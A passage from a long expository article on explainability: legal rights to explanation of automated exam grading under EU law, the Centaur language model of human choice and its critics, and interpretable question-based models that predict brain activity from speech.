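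- Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system has a serious adverse effect on them. The school or board has to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, so students probably can't rely on it before that date.

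A student could understand all this and still not know how much detail to expect in an explanation. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck point out that the Act doesn't specify a level or form of explanation, and that it is unclear whether technical interpretability alone satisfies Article 13. It is also doubtful whether the Act would cover a formula like Ofqual's, since it is not meant for software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

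Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data-protection law, already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck think that a grade generally falls outside the article if a teacher formally confirms the computer's recommendation, but formal confirmation may not be enough. In a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The same may apply to recommended grades that a teacher approves without reading the essays.

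Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court explained what that means in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Saying how far different personal data would have changed the outcome could be enough, but handing over a complicated formula or describing every step in detail is not. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which then decides what the person can see.

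The ruling concerned credit, but the Court had already held in 2017 that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data. A school could therefore tell a student which changes to an essay would have raised its score. It can do this even with an opaque model, by editing the essay, running the model again and reporting the new score. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck warn that such explanations may encourage superficial improvements.

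Some other ways of explaining an opaque model would be risky in an appeal. LIME, for example, makes random changes to an input and fits a simple model to the results, so it may give different reasons for the same grade each time it is run. A language model's own written reasons may not reflect how it produced the grade, but the Court insists on an explanation of the procedure actually used.

Neither law requires an inherently interpretable model. Rudin's proposed mandate goes further than either, since it would bar an opaque model where an interpretable one performs equally well. The laws still give schools a practical reason to prefer an interpretable model, because with one, a school can much more easily show that its explanation of a score is true.

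Even a true explanation may be of little use. Under Ofqual's formula, the student ranked 29th could have learned that ranking one place higher would have meant a C. The Court suggested this kind of information, which describes how different data would have changed the result, but it leaves the student with almost nothing to challenge.

### The case for accuracy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London argued that medicine should not put explanation ahead of accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Theories about how a treatment works have often been wrong, so careful testing is a better guide to whether it helps patients. If an opaque system makes fewer errors in such tests, choosing a readable one means more patients come to harm.

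The argument also applies fairly well to education. On its test questions, AnalyticScore's agreement with examiners was 0.06 lower than the best opaque model's. An exam board that adopted it anyway would give more students scores that an examiner would not have given, and some of those students might miss a place on a course as a result. They could reasonably ask why other people's interest in reading the formula should matter more than their grade.

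Accuracy means something different in medicine and in grading. In a medical trial, researchers can count how many patients recover, which doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion. In a test of a scoring system, they count how often it agrees with examiners, who disagree with one another and may share the same prejudices. Part of an opaque model's advantage could come from imitating those prejudices more closely. Students, unlike patients' bodies, may also adapt to the model by writing what it rewards, which would make last year's accuracy a poor guide to next year's.

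The reaction in England is also hard to explain if accuracy is all that matters. Ofqual estimated that the formula was about as reliable as ordinary marking, and people still found it unacceptable. The formula may have been less accurate than that, since the estimate assumed perfect rankings and, without exams, no one will ever know how many of the 2020 grades were wrong. But the main complaint would stand even if such predictions were usually right. A student with good work from a school with bad results would still have had a grievance, because a grade is supposed to reflect what that student can do.

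### Reasons that people can contest

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to be able to look after their own interests when institutions make important decisions about them. They need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and the reasons for a decision afterwards so that they can object to mistakes. An opaque system can deprive them of both, even if its decision is correct.

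On this view, Ofqual's formula failed even though it was readable. Students could not plan around it, because it was introduced after they had finished their courses, and nothing they had done would have changed their school's record. They could contest the rule, and public pressure eventually led to its withdrawal, but contesting a rule is very different from being able to point to a mistake in one's own grade.

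The Massachusetts case is harder for Vredenburgh's position. A person read the essay, compared it with the rubric and gave it a better score, so nobody needed the model's reasons to prove that the zero was wrong. It could be enough to guarantee every student a human re-mark with written reasons and let the model remain opaque. This would be cheaper than replacing the scoring system, and it would satisfy most people who just want the right grade.

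Appeals can correct a mistake only if someone suspects it first. A three that should have been a four is harder to notice than a zero for a full essay. A list of what the computer found in the answer would help a student decide whether to appeal, which matters more if a failed request costs $50.

### Opacity as a way to avoid accountability

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, focus more on what institutions can hide than on what an individual student is owed. In economics, a principal, such as a house owner, relies on an agent, such as a builder, who knows more about the work and may cut corners. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the organisations that develop and use automated decision systems as the agents.

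These organisations often say that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both dangers can be real, but point out that secrecy also protects an agent who has chosen a cheap or biased system. They define gaming narrowly, as behaviour that earns someone an undeserved good result. By this definition, a student who adds rare words to a weak essay is gaming the system, but one who learns that the scoring rewards evidence and then finds better evidence is not.

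Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with information that is safe to publish, which they call an error profile. It shows how often a system errs in each direction and for which groups. Suppose two systems each give the wrong score to 6% of essays. The first system's wrong scores are too high as often as they are too low. The second system scores 5% of essays too low and 1% too high, and most of those scored too low are by students still learning English. The second profile would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the organisation would have to explain the pattern or reveal more about the system. Cofone and Strandburg would also vary disclosure by audience, so an auditor might see details that competitors could not.

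This approach doesn't require a readable model. They think people exaggerate how much of an obstacle technical opacity is, since an organisation can always describe its training data and main design choices. The approach suits essay scoring well. Texas reports how many scores its re-markers raised, but this can't serve as an error profile, because schools choose which tests are re-marked and have little reason to send in those scored too high. Massachusetts could use the human scores it already collects to publish how often the computer is too harsh or too lenient, and for whom, without revealing anything about how the system works.

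The theory fits the English case less well. Ofqual published its formula with worked examples and checked the results for bias, and an error profile of the kind Cofone and Strandburg recommend would probably have looked reassuring. It is also hard to say whose agent Ofqual was. Universities and future students wanted grades to keep their value, while the students of 2020 wanted grades that reflected their own work, and all of them are part of the public. More disclosure could have made that conflict clearer, but someone would still have had to resolve it.

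## Centaur, a language model that predicts human choices

Students want the reasons for a grade so they can challenge it or do better next time, whereas psychologists want the reasons for people's choices because finding them is the purpose of their research. Centaur is a language model that predicts the choices people make in psychology experiments, such as choosing between two slot machines, usually more accurately than psychologists' own theories. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in July 2025, as a first step towards a single theory of the human mind. Several groups of cognitive scientists have since argued that it will not lead to anything close to such a theory.

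### Ten million choices written out as text

Binz and colleagues began with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion weights, and trained it further on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They looked for experiments with public choice-by-choice data that they could put into words without losing much information, and wrote them out by hand.

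Each document covers one participant's whole session. It starts with the instructions, for example that there are two slot machines, B and C, and that the goal is to win points. Then it lists each choice and its result, such as pressing C and losing 8 points, pressing B and getting nothing, and pressing B again and winning a point. In other experiments, people choose between a guaranteed 3 points and an 80% chance of 4, watch for repeated letters, or forecast the weather from tarot cards.

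Retraining all of Llama's weights would have been expensive, so the team left them alone and added a small correction to each layer:

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

Here $X$ is the layer's input, $Y$ its output and $W$ its original weights. $L_1$ reduces the input to eight numbers, $L_2$ expands these to the size of the output, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W$ has a million weights, while $L_1$ and $L_2$ have 16,000 between them. Over the whole model, the method added roughly 100 million weights, or 0.15% of the original number. The loss counted only the pieces of text that recorded a person's choice, so training rewarded the model for predicting choices, not for completing the instructions. Training took about five days on a single processor.

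The result is as opaque as Llama. Nobody can look at the new weights and find out what Centaur has learned about people.

### Against the psychologists' own models

A cognitive model is a short set of equations for what might be going on in someone's head. One of the simplest, the Rescorla–Wagner model, gives each slot machine a value $V$ and updates it after every reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \lambda\,(r - V), \qquad p_1 = \frac{e^{\beta V_1}}{e^{\beta V_1} + e^{\beta V_2}}$$

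The learning rate $\lambda$ measures how quickly a person changes their mind, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the machine they think is better. Suppose both machines start with a value of 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 2.5. A win of 1 on the first machine raises its value to 0.75, and the model then predicts a 65% chance that the person will choose it next. A psychologist can read each setting as a claim about the person.

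Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with 14 cognitive models, which together covered most of the experiments. They trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. They scored each model by the usual language-model loss, counting only the participants' choices. Lower is better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, the cognitive models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58. A model that gave every actual choice a probability of 64% would score 0.44, and one that gave each 57% would score 0.56. Centaur scored better than the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments that a cognitive model covered.

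Centaur's advantage is clear but modest, and the way the comparison was set up contributed to it. The team fitted each cognitive model with the same settings for all participants in an experiment, whereas psychologists normally fit a model to each person. Centaur's weights were also the same for everyone, but it takes a participant's earlier choices as input. It can therefore adjust its predictions for someone who is unusually cautious or stubborn, which a model with a fixed learning rate can't do.

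In two of the experiments, Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models came from what it learned about each person from their earlier answers. In one, people chose between gambles, and in the other, between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. People don't always answer the same question in the same way, which limits how well anyone can predict an answer from the question alone. Psychologists call this limit the noise ceiling. Centaur went well beyond the estimated ceiling in both experiments, which is possible only because it uses more than the question. When the team made it predict each answer without the earlier ones, it did no better than the cognitive models, and both reached about half the ceiling.

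### New stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments it had not seen, because a model trained on 160 experiments might do well only on those. They began with a new version of the two-step task.

In the usual version, a participant takes one of two spaceships to one of two planets and asks an alien there for treasure. Each ship flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. Suppose a ship makes the rarer trip and the alien hands over some treasure. A person who repeats whatever paid off will take the same ship again, but a person who thinks about the routes will take the other one, since it usually goes to that planet. The standard cognitive model mixes the two habits of mind:

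$$Q = \tau\,Q_{\text{planning}} + (1-\tau)\,Q_{\text{repeating}}$$

$Q$ is the value of a spaceship, and $\tau$ measures how much the person plans. In the new version, people travelled by magic carpet instead of spaceship, but the structure was the same.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
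| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The cognitive model's 0.98 in the second row is hardly better than guessing among three options, which would score 1.10. Binz and colleagues took the model's settings from a related task with two options and did not refit them, so the score is stronger evidence that those settings transfer badly than that the theory is wrong. They did not refit Centaur either, but it still did well, so a psychologist with a new experiment and no data yet would rather start from Centaur.

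The team tested Centaur on six more kinds of task, including moral dilemmas and economic games, and reports that it captured human behaviour in all of them. On one, a long sequence of decisions, its lead over Llama could have been due to chance ($p = 0.144$).

### From Centaur's predictions to a readable rule

None of this tells a psychologist why people choose as they do. Binz and colleagues tried to get from one to the other with scientific regret minimization, a method that Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed in 2020. Any readable theory gets some choices wrong, and many of these errors are worthless to a researcher because the person slipped or chose on a whim. The method uses an opaque model to pick out the errors worth studying. For each choice $a_i$, it calculates

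$$\text{regret}_i = \ln p_{\text{opaque}}(a_i) - \ln p_{\text{theory}}(a_i)$$

Suppose a theory gave two choices a probability of 10% each. If the opaque model gave the first 12%, the regret is 0.18 and the choice was probably a fluke. If it gave the second 90%, the regret is 2.2 and the theory missed something that made the choice predictable.

Researchers have usually had to run a very large experiment first, just to train the opaque model. Binz and colleagues wanted to see whether Centaur could do the job for an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. In it, people chose between two products, each of which four experts had marked as good (1) or bad (0). The experts differed in reliability, from 90% for the first to 60% for the fourth. The original study had considered three strategies, all of which add up the marks with different weights:

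| Strategy | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh by reliability | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Count the good marks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the best expert | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

In the last strategy, each expert outvotes all the less reliable ones combined, so the fourth expert matters only when each of the first three rates the products equally.

The team then gave people's choices to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to explain them. The researchers picked one of its several explanations that interested them, which was that people count the good marks and, if the products tie, follow the most reliable expert. They turned this explanation into an equation and found that it fitted the choices better than the three original strategies did.

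To compare the fits they used the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

$L$ is the probability the model gives to all the observed choices together, and $k$ is the number of settings that researchers adjusted to fit them. A lower AIC is better. The $2k$ term raises the AIC for each extra setting, because extra settings can improve the fit just by matching noise. For example, if a model with one setting gives each of 100 observed choices a probability of 60%, its AIC is $2 + 102.2 = 104.2$. If a model with three settings gives each choice 70%, its AIC is $6 + 71.3 = 77.3$, so it is the better model despite its two extra settings.

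DeepSeek-R1's strategy scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. A gap that large meant the strategy had missed a good deal of regularity in people's choices. The researchers found that in the ten choices with the greatest regret, people had always picked the product with fewer positive ratings but a favorable one from a more reliable expert. In the six examples they print, the first expert prefers one product, the second and third prefer the other, and the fourth has no preference. DeepSeek-R1's strategy follows the majority in these cases, whereas people followed the first expert.

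So the switch between the two rules was too abrupt. The team replaced it with a blend, in which $\sigma$ is a setting between 0 and 1 for each person:

$$w = \sigma\,w_{\text{best expert}} + (1-\sigma)\,w_{\text{count}}$$

The blend, which anyone can read, had an AIC of 71.7, about the same as Centaur's. The difference of 0.8 is no evidence that the blend is better ($e^{0.8/2} \approx 1.5$, or odds of about three to two), but matching Centaur was enough to close the accuracy gap on this experiment.

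### What the blend does and doesn't establish

This is a neat result for such a small experiment, but the blend itself has barely been tested. Binz and colleagues report no test on new data. They scored the blend on the same people whose choices had suggested it. AIC penalizes adjustable parameters, but it doesn't correct for choosing an equation to remove errors the researchers had already seen. They also scored it on fewer than ten people, because they used only the held-out participants, a tenth of fewer than 100.

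The researchers could have run a better check by fitting the blend to the other nine-tenths of the participants and comparing it with the older strategies. Centaur's own score on those participants would mean little because it had trained on them, but the blend had not been trained on their choices.

The tie with Centaur is also hard to interpret, because the $k$ in AIC has no obvious value for a language model. Counting Centaur's billions of weights would make its score absurd, while counting none of them would apply no penalty for its training. If $k$ is zero for Centaur, the blend gave the choices a higher probability than Centaur did. That would be unsurprising, since the researchers adjusted $\beta$ and $\sigma$ to each person's choices but did not adjust Centaur in this way.

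A different problem concerns what the blend means. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple rules instead of weighing the experts by reliability. But the blend's weights for the four experts work out as

$$1, \quad 1 - 0.5\sigma, \quad 1 - 0.75\sigma, \quad 1 - 0.875\sigma$$

which is just another way of weighing them. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, the weights are 1, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.74, not far from the original reliability weights, which are 1, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.67 on the same scale. With $\sigma$ above 0.8, the first expert outvotes the second and third together, as in the six printed examples. The choices count against the particular weights in the original study. They can't tell a person who mixes two rules from a person who weighs the experts but trusts the best one far more than the others, because both follow the same equation.

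The case shows that an opaque model can reveal a fault in a readable theory, and that a person can sometimes repair the fault in one step. The case was favourable because each product had four yes-or-no marks and there was a short rule to find. It is unclear how often the method would work on the other experiments in Psych-101.

### Taking the instructions away

If Centaur works out what a task requires and then predicts how people will do it, removing the instructions should ruin its predictions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best. They changed the text in three ways:

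1. They deleted the instructions and kept the record of what the participant saw and did.
2. They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J, whatever came before or after.
3. They deleted everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed.

With the instructions missing or false, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks and the original Llama on two. With only the keys, it still beat the cognitive models on two tasks. It did significantly worse in every case than with the full text, so it was using the missing information, but it could evidently predict choices without much of it. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the data.

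The test does not fully support the first half of that conclusion. Someone who read the record of fifty rounds of a game without the rules could still learn a lot about the task. The instruction to answer J is also a strange test of a model built to predict a participant's choices. If the record shows someone pressing other keys, the best prediction is that they will keep doing so, and a model that followed the instruction would predict that person less accurately.

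The keys-only result is more damaging. A list of key presses contains no rewards or stimuli, so Centaur can only learn habits from it, such as repeating or alternating. These habits are real human behaviour, and the cognitive models can fairly be criticised for leaving them out. But they have little to do with how people learn which tree grows best in a garden, the subject of one of the four experiments. Some of Centaur's lead over the cognitive models therefore comes from predicting habits that those models were not designed to explain.

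### Predicting the next choice and playing the whole game

In all these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and was then given the person's actual choice. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that a model can predict well under these conditions and still behave nothing like a person when it plays the whole game itself.

Their example is a game with two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap without warning. Imagine a player who stays with the first machine for 52 rounds and then changes to the second for the remaining 48. A model that says only "same again", with a probability of 98/99, has an average loss of

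$$-\frac{98\ln\frac{98}{99} + \ln\frac{1}{99}}{99} \approx 0.056$$

which is superb. It misses a single choice, but that choice is the only one that shows learning. If the model plays by itself, it will usually stay on one machine for a very long time, and when it does change, the change has nothing to do with the rewards.

Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play this game 32 times, feeding its own choices and their outcomes back to it. People normally change machines a few rounds after a swap, but Centaur adapted only weakly. In some runs it never left the first machine, and in others it went back and forth as if at random. The original Llama predicted choices less well but adapted more convincingly. The comparison of prediction scores is less interesting because the benchmark was an artificial Rescorla–Wagner learner rather than people.

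Centaur was not trained on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to discover an unstated sorting rule and notice when it changes. It made far more errors on the test than people do. A cognitive model designed for the test did better than Centaur at both predicting people's choices and taking the test itself.

The results for a third task are harder to reconcile with the *Nature* paper. In the horizon task, people choose between two machines and know whether they have one free choice or six. With six, they explore more at first because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play this game by itself, and found that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not explore more when it had more choices left, and did not improve over the six rounds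 as people do. Centaur could earn about as much as people while playing differently, but the two findings about exploration seem to conflict. The teams measured exploration differently, one by fitting a bonus for information and the other by counting how often the model picked the better machine.

This matters for one use that Binz and colleagues suggest, trying out an experiment on Centaur before paying people to take part. Researchers don't need to know how the model works to do this. Chemists, for example, use AlphaFold even though it doesn't simulate how proteins fold. But to stand in for participants, Centaur has to produce the effect that researchers are looking for, and in these three tasks it often didn't.

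### Other language models with a briefing

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) asked whether the special training was necessary. They gave five general-purpose language models a file describing the reward scheme of the two-step task and had them predict 300 human decisions. The losses ranged from 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1. Centaur's published loss was 0.51, and the cognitive model's was 0.61.

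If ordinary models can come this close after a short briefing, Centaur's score seems weaker evidence that it has captured something about the mind. But the comparison has serious weaknesses, some of which Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge. They couldn't read the probabilities from most of the models, so they asked for each decision 150 times and counted the answers. They used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so the counts are a poor estimate of the probability a model assigns to each answer. Centaur's figure came directly from its probabilities, across 9,702 choices.

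In a control test, the researchers removed information about the current round's reward from the file. Llama 4 Maverick's loss rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to the 0.693 that guessing would give. Centaur, like a participant, learns the reward for a round only after the choice. The rival models seem to have owed most of their success to information that neither Centaur nor the participants had when the choice was made. The experiment shows that a good score may come from the information a model is given, but it doesn't show that Centaur's training was unnecessary.

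### Whether prediction is explanation

Even if Centaur had passed all these tests, its sharpest critics would still say that it explains nothing. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) write in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that if it behaved like a person under every manipulation, it would still be unclear what anyone had learned about the mind. They also argue that it has not faced severe tests, and that without the basic limits of human cognition, it behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experimenter makes simple changes or gives it absurd instructions.

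In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and that much of its value lies in what it rules out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but a language model could learn data with that pattern as readily as it learned the real data. If Centaur had predicted badly, nobody could say which idea about the mind had failed, because the problem might have been the training data, the training method or any of 70 billion weights.

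They are right about language models in general, but less clearly right about Centaur after training. In one experiment, Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy, but those of an artificial player with similar statistics with only 35% accuracy. So the trained model does rule out some behaviour. But the only way to find out what it rules out is to test it case by case, whereas a psychologist can see what the Rescorla–Wagner model rules out by looking at its equation.

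Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring from matching behaviour that a machine and a person work in the same way. Centaur's training rewarded it for matching human choices, so we should expect the match regardless of how the model works internally. Its weights stay fixed during a task, while a person learns from round to round. It can use information from an entire session, while people can hold about three or four things in mind. The same reasoning applies to the claim that Centaur's internal activity has become more like the brain's, since a model and a brain that process the same game will both carry information about it.

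Binz and colleagues conclude that the next step is to turn Centaur into a unified theory, so they don't quite claim what these critics deny. Orr and colleagues note that an earlier version of the paper made a stronger claim. The main disagreement is over whether Centaur is progress towards such a theory. Orr and colleagues say it leads instead towards a model of behaviour that leaves out cognition.

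Breiman would probably have favoured Centaur, because he thought that a model which predicts nature badly can teach us little about it, however readable it is. Centaur predicts choices better than the cognitive models do, which indicates that they are missing something. But Breiman's argument works better against a poor theory than in favour of an opaque one. Centaur's better predictions are a reason to doubt the two-step equation, but they don't show what should replace it.

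### What a science can do with the predictions

Scientists can use accurate predictions to estimate how much they have left to explain. Before Centaur, a psychologist whose model of some task had a loss of 0.56 could not easily tell whether the remaining error was noise. If Centaur reaches 0.44 on the same choices, the loss can be reduced by at least 0.12. This is only a lower bound, because Centaur may also miss predictable patterns. When it had to predict choices between gambles separately, it did no better than the cognitive models, reaching about halfway to the noise ceiling, so a theorist who took its score as the limit would have stopped looking for a better model too early.

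Prediction can also show where a theory goes wrong, as it did with the four experts. The criticisms of Centaur are useful here. Regret is large wherever Centaur uses a pattern that the theory leaves out, and Liu and Ding showed that this pattern can be as trivial as a person's habit of pressing the same key. A researcher could calculate the regret twice, once with the full record and once with only the key presses. Where the key presses alone predict the choices, the theory needs a term for habit, like the one some two-step models already include. The remaining choices are better places to look for a fault in the theory itself.

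Neither use makes Centaur an explanation, and more data on people's choices won't settle some questions. The blend and the steeper weighting of experts make identical predictions, so accuracy in predicting choices can't show which one people use. Tracking where people look could help, because someone who follows the best expert and only sometimes counts the others should tend to look at that expert's mark first, and may stop there. Orr and colleagues complain that the work on Centaur left out data such as eye movements and what people say as they think, which psychologists have long used to tell such processes apart.

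## Predicting brain activity from language with readable questions

Neuroscientists use ordinary language models to predict brain activity while people listen to speech, but they can't learn from a good prediction alone what a part of the brain responds to. A readable model built from 35 yes-or-no questions predicts that activity about as well as these opaque models.

### How an encoding model works

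Functional MRI, or fMRI, measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby brain cells after a few seconds. A scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. An encoding model predicts each voxel's activity from the words a person is hearing:

1. Someone listens to hours of recorded stories in the scanner.
2. A program turns each stretch of the transcript into a list of numbers, $x$.
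3. For each voxel, a regression learns how much weight to give each number. Because the blood responds late, it uses the numbers from several earlier moments.
4. Researchers predict the activity for stories that the regression has not seen, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

The prediction for voxel $v$ at time $t$ is

$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_{d}\sum_{i} w_{v,i,d}\; x_i(t-d)$$

where $d$ runs over the delays. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean that the model predicts nothing.

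The regression is simple, so whether the model is readable depends on the numbers from step 2. An older readable set, Eng1000, describes each word by how often it occurs near each of 985 other words. Many researchers now get better predictions of brain activity from a language model's hidden activity, which is the thousands of numbers that one of its layers computes while processing the same text.

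Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, question the popular explanation that language models predict brain activity well because brains and models both work by predicting the next word. Within a language model, the activity that best predicted future words was worse than other activity at predicting the brain's. They think language models do well because they capture many different features of language. In a later commentary, *Language Models*, Antonello adds that the brain can appear to encode a word before it arrives simply because earlier words in a sentence carry information about later ones.

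The same breadth makes the hidden activity uninformative. If a voxel's activity follows the 2,071st number in a layer, a neuroscientist still doesn't know whether the voxel responds to places, people or long words.

### From 674 questions to 35

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) replaced the hidden activity with answers to yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, such as "Does the input mention time?", and two smaller language models answered them for every ten-word stretch of the stories. Each answer became a 1 or a 0. The preprint *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) started from 606 questions and kept 35 that were useful and covered different subjects. Chandan Singh had also led the work on Aug-Linear, which likewise uses a language model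 to prepare the inputs for a simple formula.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate questions | 674 | 606 |
| Questions in the compact model | 29 | 35 |
| Participants | 3 | 8 |
| Average correlation, three participants | 0.116 (larger model) | 0.097 (compact model) |
| Compared with Eng1000 | 26% higher | 13.9% higher |
| Compared with LLaMA's hidden activity | 7% lower | 12.0% higher |

Another table in the 2024 paper gives average correlations of 0.114 for the questions and 0.097 for Eng1000, a lead of about 18% rather than 26%. The result for 29 questions, a correlation of 0.122 against 0.118 for Eng1000, comes from one participant. The 2024 and 2025 correlations aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 figures imply a correlation of only about 0.085 for Eng1000.

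All the correlations are also very small. At a correlation of 0.097, a model explains less than 1% of a voxel's variation ($0.097^2 \approx 0.009$). The average is low partly because it covers the whole cortex, much of which has little to do with language, and partly because the recordings contain a lot of noise that no model could predict.

The lead over LLaMA grew from 12% with all the data (20 hours for each of the three original participants and 5 hours for each of the five new ones) to 43% with only five stories per person, about 75 minutes. A public review of the preprint in *Open reviews* (2026) objects to reporting such small differences as percentages. The reviewer read the correlations off a chart as about 0.015 and 0.025, so the 43% lead is a difference of roughly 0.01.

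### What small, noisy data does to the trade-off

A regression has to estimate every weight from noisy recordings, and each estimate adds some error to the predictions. In a simplified case with unrelated inputs and ordinary regression, the correlation on new data is roughly

$$r \approx \frac{S}{\sqrt{S + (1-S)\,\dfrac{p}{n-p}}}$$

where $S$ is the share of the voxel's variation that the inputs could explain with perfect weights, $p$ is the number of inputs and $n$ the number of measurements. Suppose that 35 questions could explain 5% of the variation, and 1,000 numbers from a language model could explain 8%. Five of the stories in the 2024 study provide about 1,700 measurements, and the full set provides about 27,000.

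| Training data | 35 questions | 1,000 opaque numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Five stories | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| All stories | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The opaque numbers contain more information in both rows, but the regression can use the extra information only with the larger dataset. Real encoding models use ridge regression, which pulls uncertain weights towards zero. This makes extra inputs less harmful, so the actual differences are smaller than in the example.

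The questions also bring in knowledge from outside the recordings. People wrote many of them, and GPT-4 added more, some modelled on explanations of single voxels in earlier research. The regression therefore doesn't have to learn from an hour of brain scans that places or numbers are worth tracking.

If this account is right, opaque inputs should do better where the signal is clearer, and there is some evidence that they do. According to the reviewer, LLaMA clearly beat the questions in one of the three original participants, the one whose brain activity the 2024 questions had predicted best.

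Singh and colleagues also tried the questions on recordings from 1,268 electrodes placed directly on the brains of nine people, who all heard the same half-hour podcast. Electrodes track brain activity much more closely in time than fMRI does. The preprint's abstract claims that the questions outperform existing methods here too, but the model in this test also used acoustic measurements, and it did only about as well as one using the hidden activity of GPT-2 XL. The reviewer notes that the questions alone were among the weakest inputs. Half an hour is very little data, so dataset size can't be the only thing that determines how well the questions do.

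The comparison with five stories has a more serious problem. The team chose the 35 questions using the full training data from three people, then tested them with less data. They made no such selection from LLaMA's hidden activity. A neuroscientist with an hour of recordings from a new participant could fairly use the questions, because they have already been chosen. But the questions may have predicted better because there were few of them, not because people can read them. The reviewer suggests choosing 35 numbers from the language model's activity by a similar procedure. If these predicted equally well, readability would have neither reduced nor improved accuracy.

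Two other choices may have favoured the questions. LLaMA received only ten words at a time, and the team compressed each person's voxels into 100 patterns before fitting the models, which may have removed detail that only a richer set of inputs could predict. The reviewer doesn't expect either choice to change the results dramatically, and accepts that the 35 questions perform about as well as the opaque inputs and are easier to interpret. This is the safest reading of the evidence, and it is surprising because readable models are usually less accurate on text.

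### Choosing the questions

A map of weights for the question about specific locations looks like a discovery about the brain, and in part it is. The weights are high in three regions that neuroscientists already associate with places. But the map also depends on the other questions in the model. Suppose that a voxel's activity is $3A + B$, where $A$ and $B$ are the answers to two questions. Someone who used their sum and difference as inputs would write the same prediction as

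$$3A + B = 2(A+B) + 1(A-B)$$

The predictions are identical, but the weights and maps are different. Accurate predictions therefore can't show that the brain divides language the way the questions do.

Experts' judgements of which questions would be important matched the data only loosely. Singh and colleagues asked researchers on four mailing lists to rate the importance of each question, and 12 replied. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.31 with the ranking by predictive performance, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.071$). Technical vocabulary mattered considerably more than the experts expected.

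Any short list will also leave things out. *Brain–AI Alignment in Naturalistic Movies* describes a similar approach applied to film, with 11 features labelled by Google's Gemini. Its author acknowledges that these features miss much of the experience of watching a film, such as fine visual detail and long-running storylines.

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, took their candidate features from a sparse autoencoder instead of writing a list of questions. They used scans of eight people who had heard each of 200 sentences three times. They predicted the brain responses from about 32,000 features of a small Google model, plus the average surprisal of the words in each sentence, calculated with the same model. Predicting a typical voxel's response took 18 features. The predictions were about as accurate as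 those from the model's raw activity, and more accurate than those from Benara and colleagues' questions.

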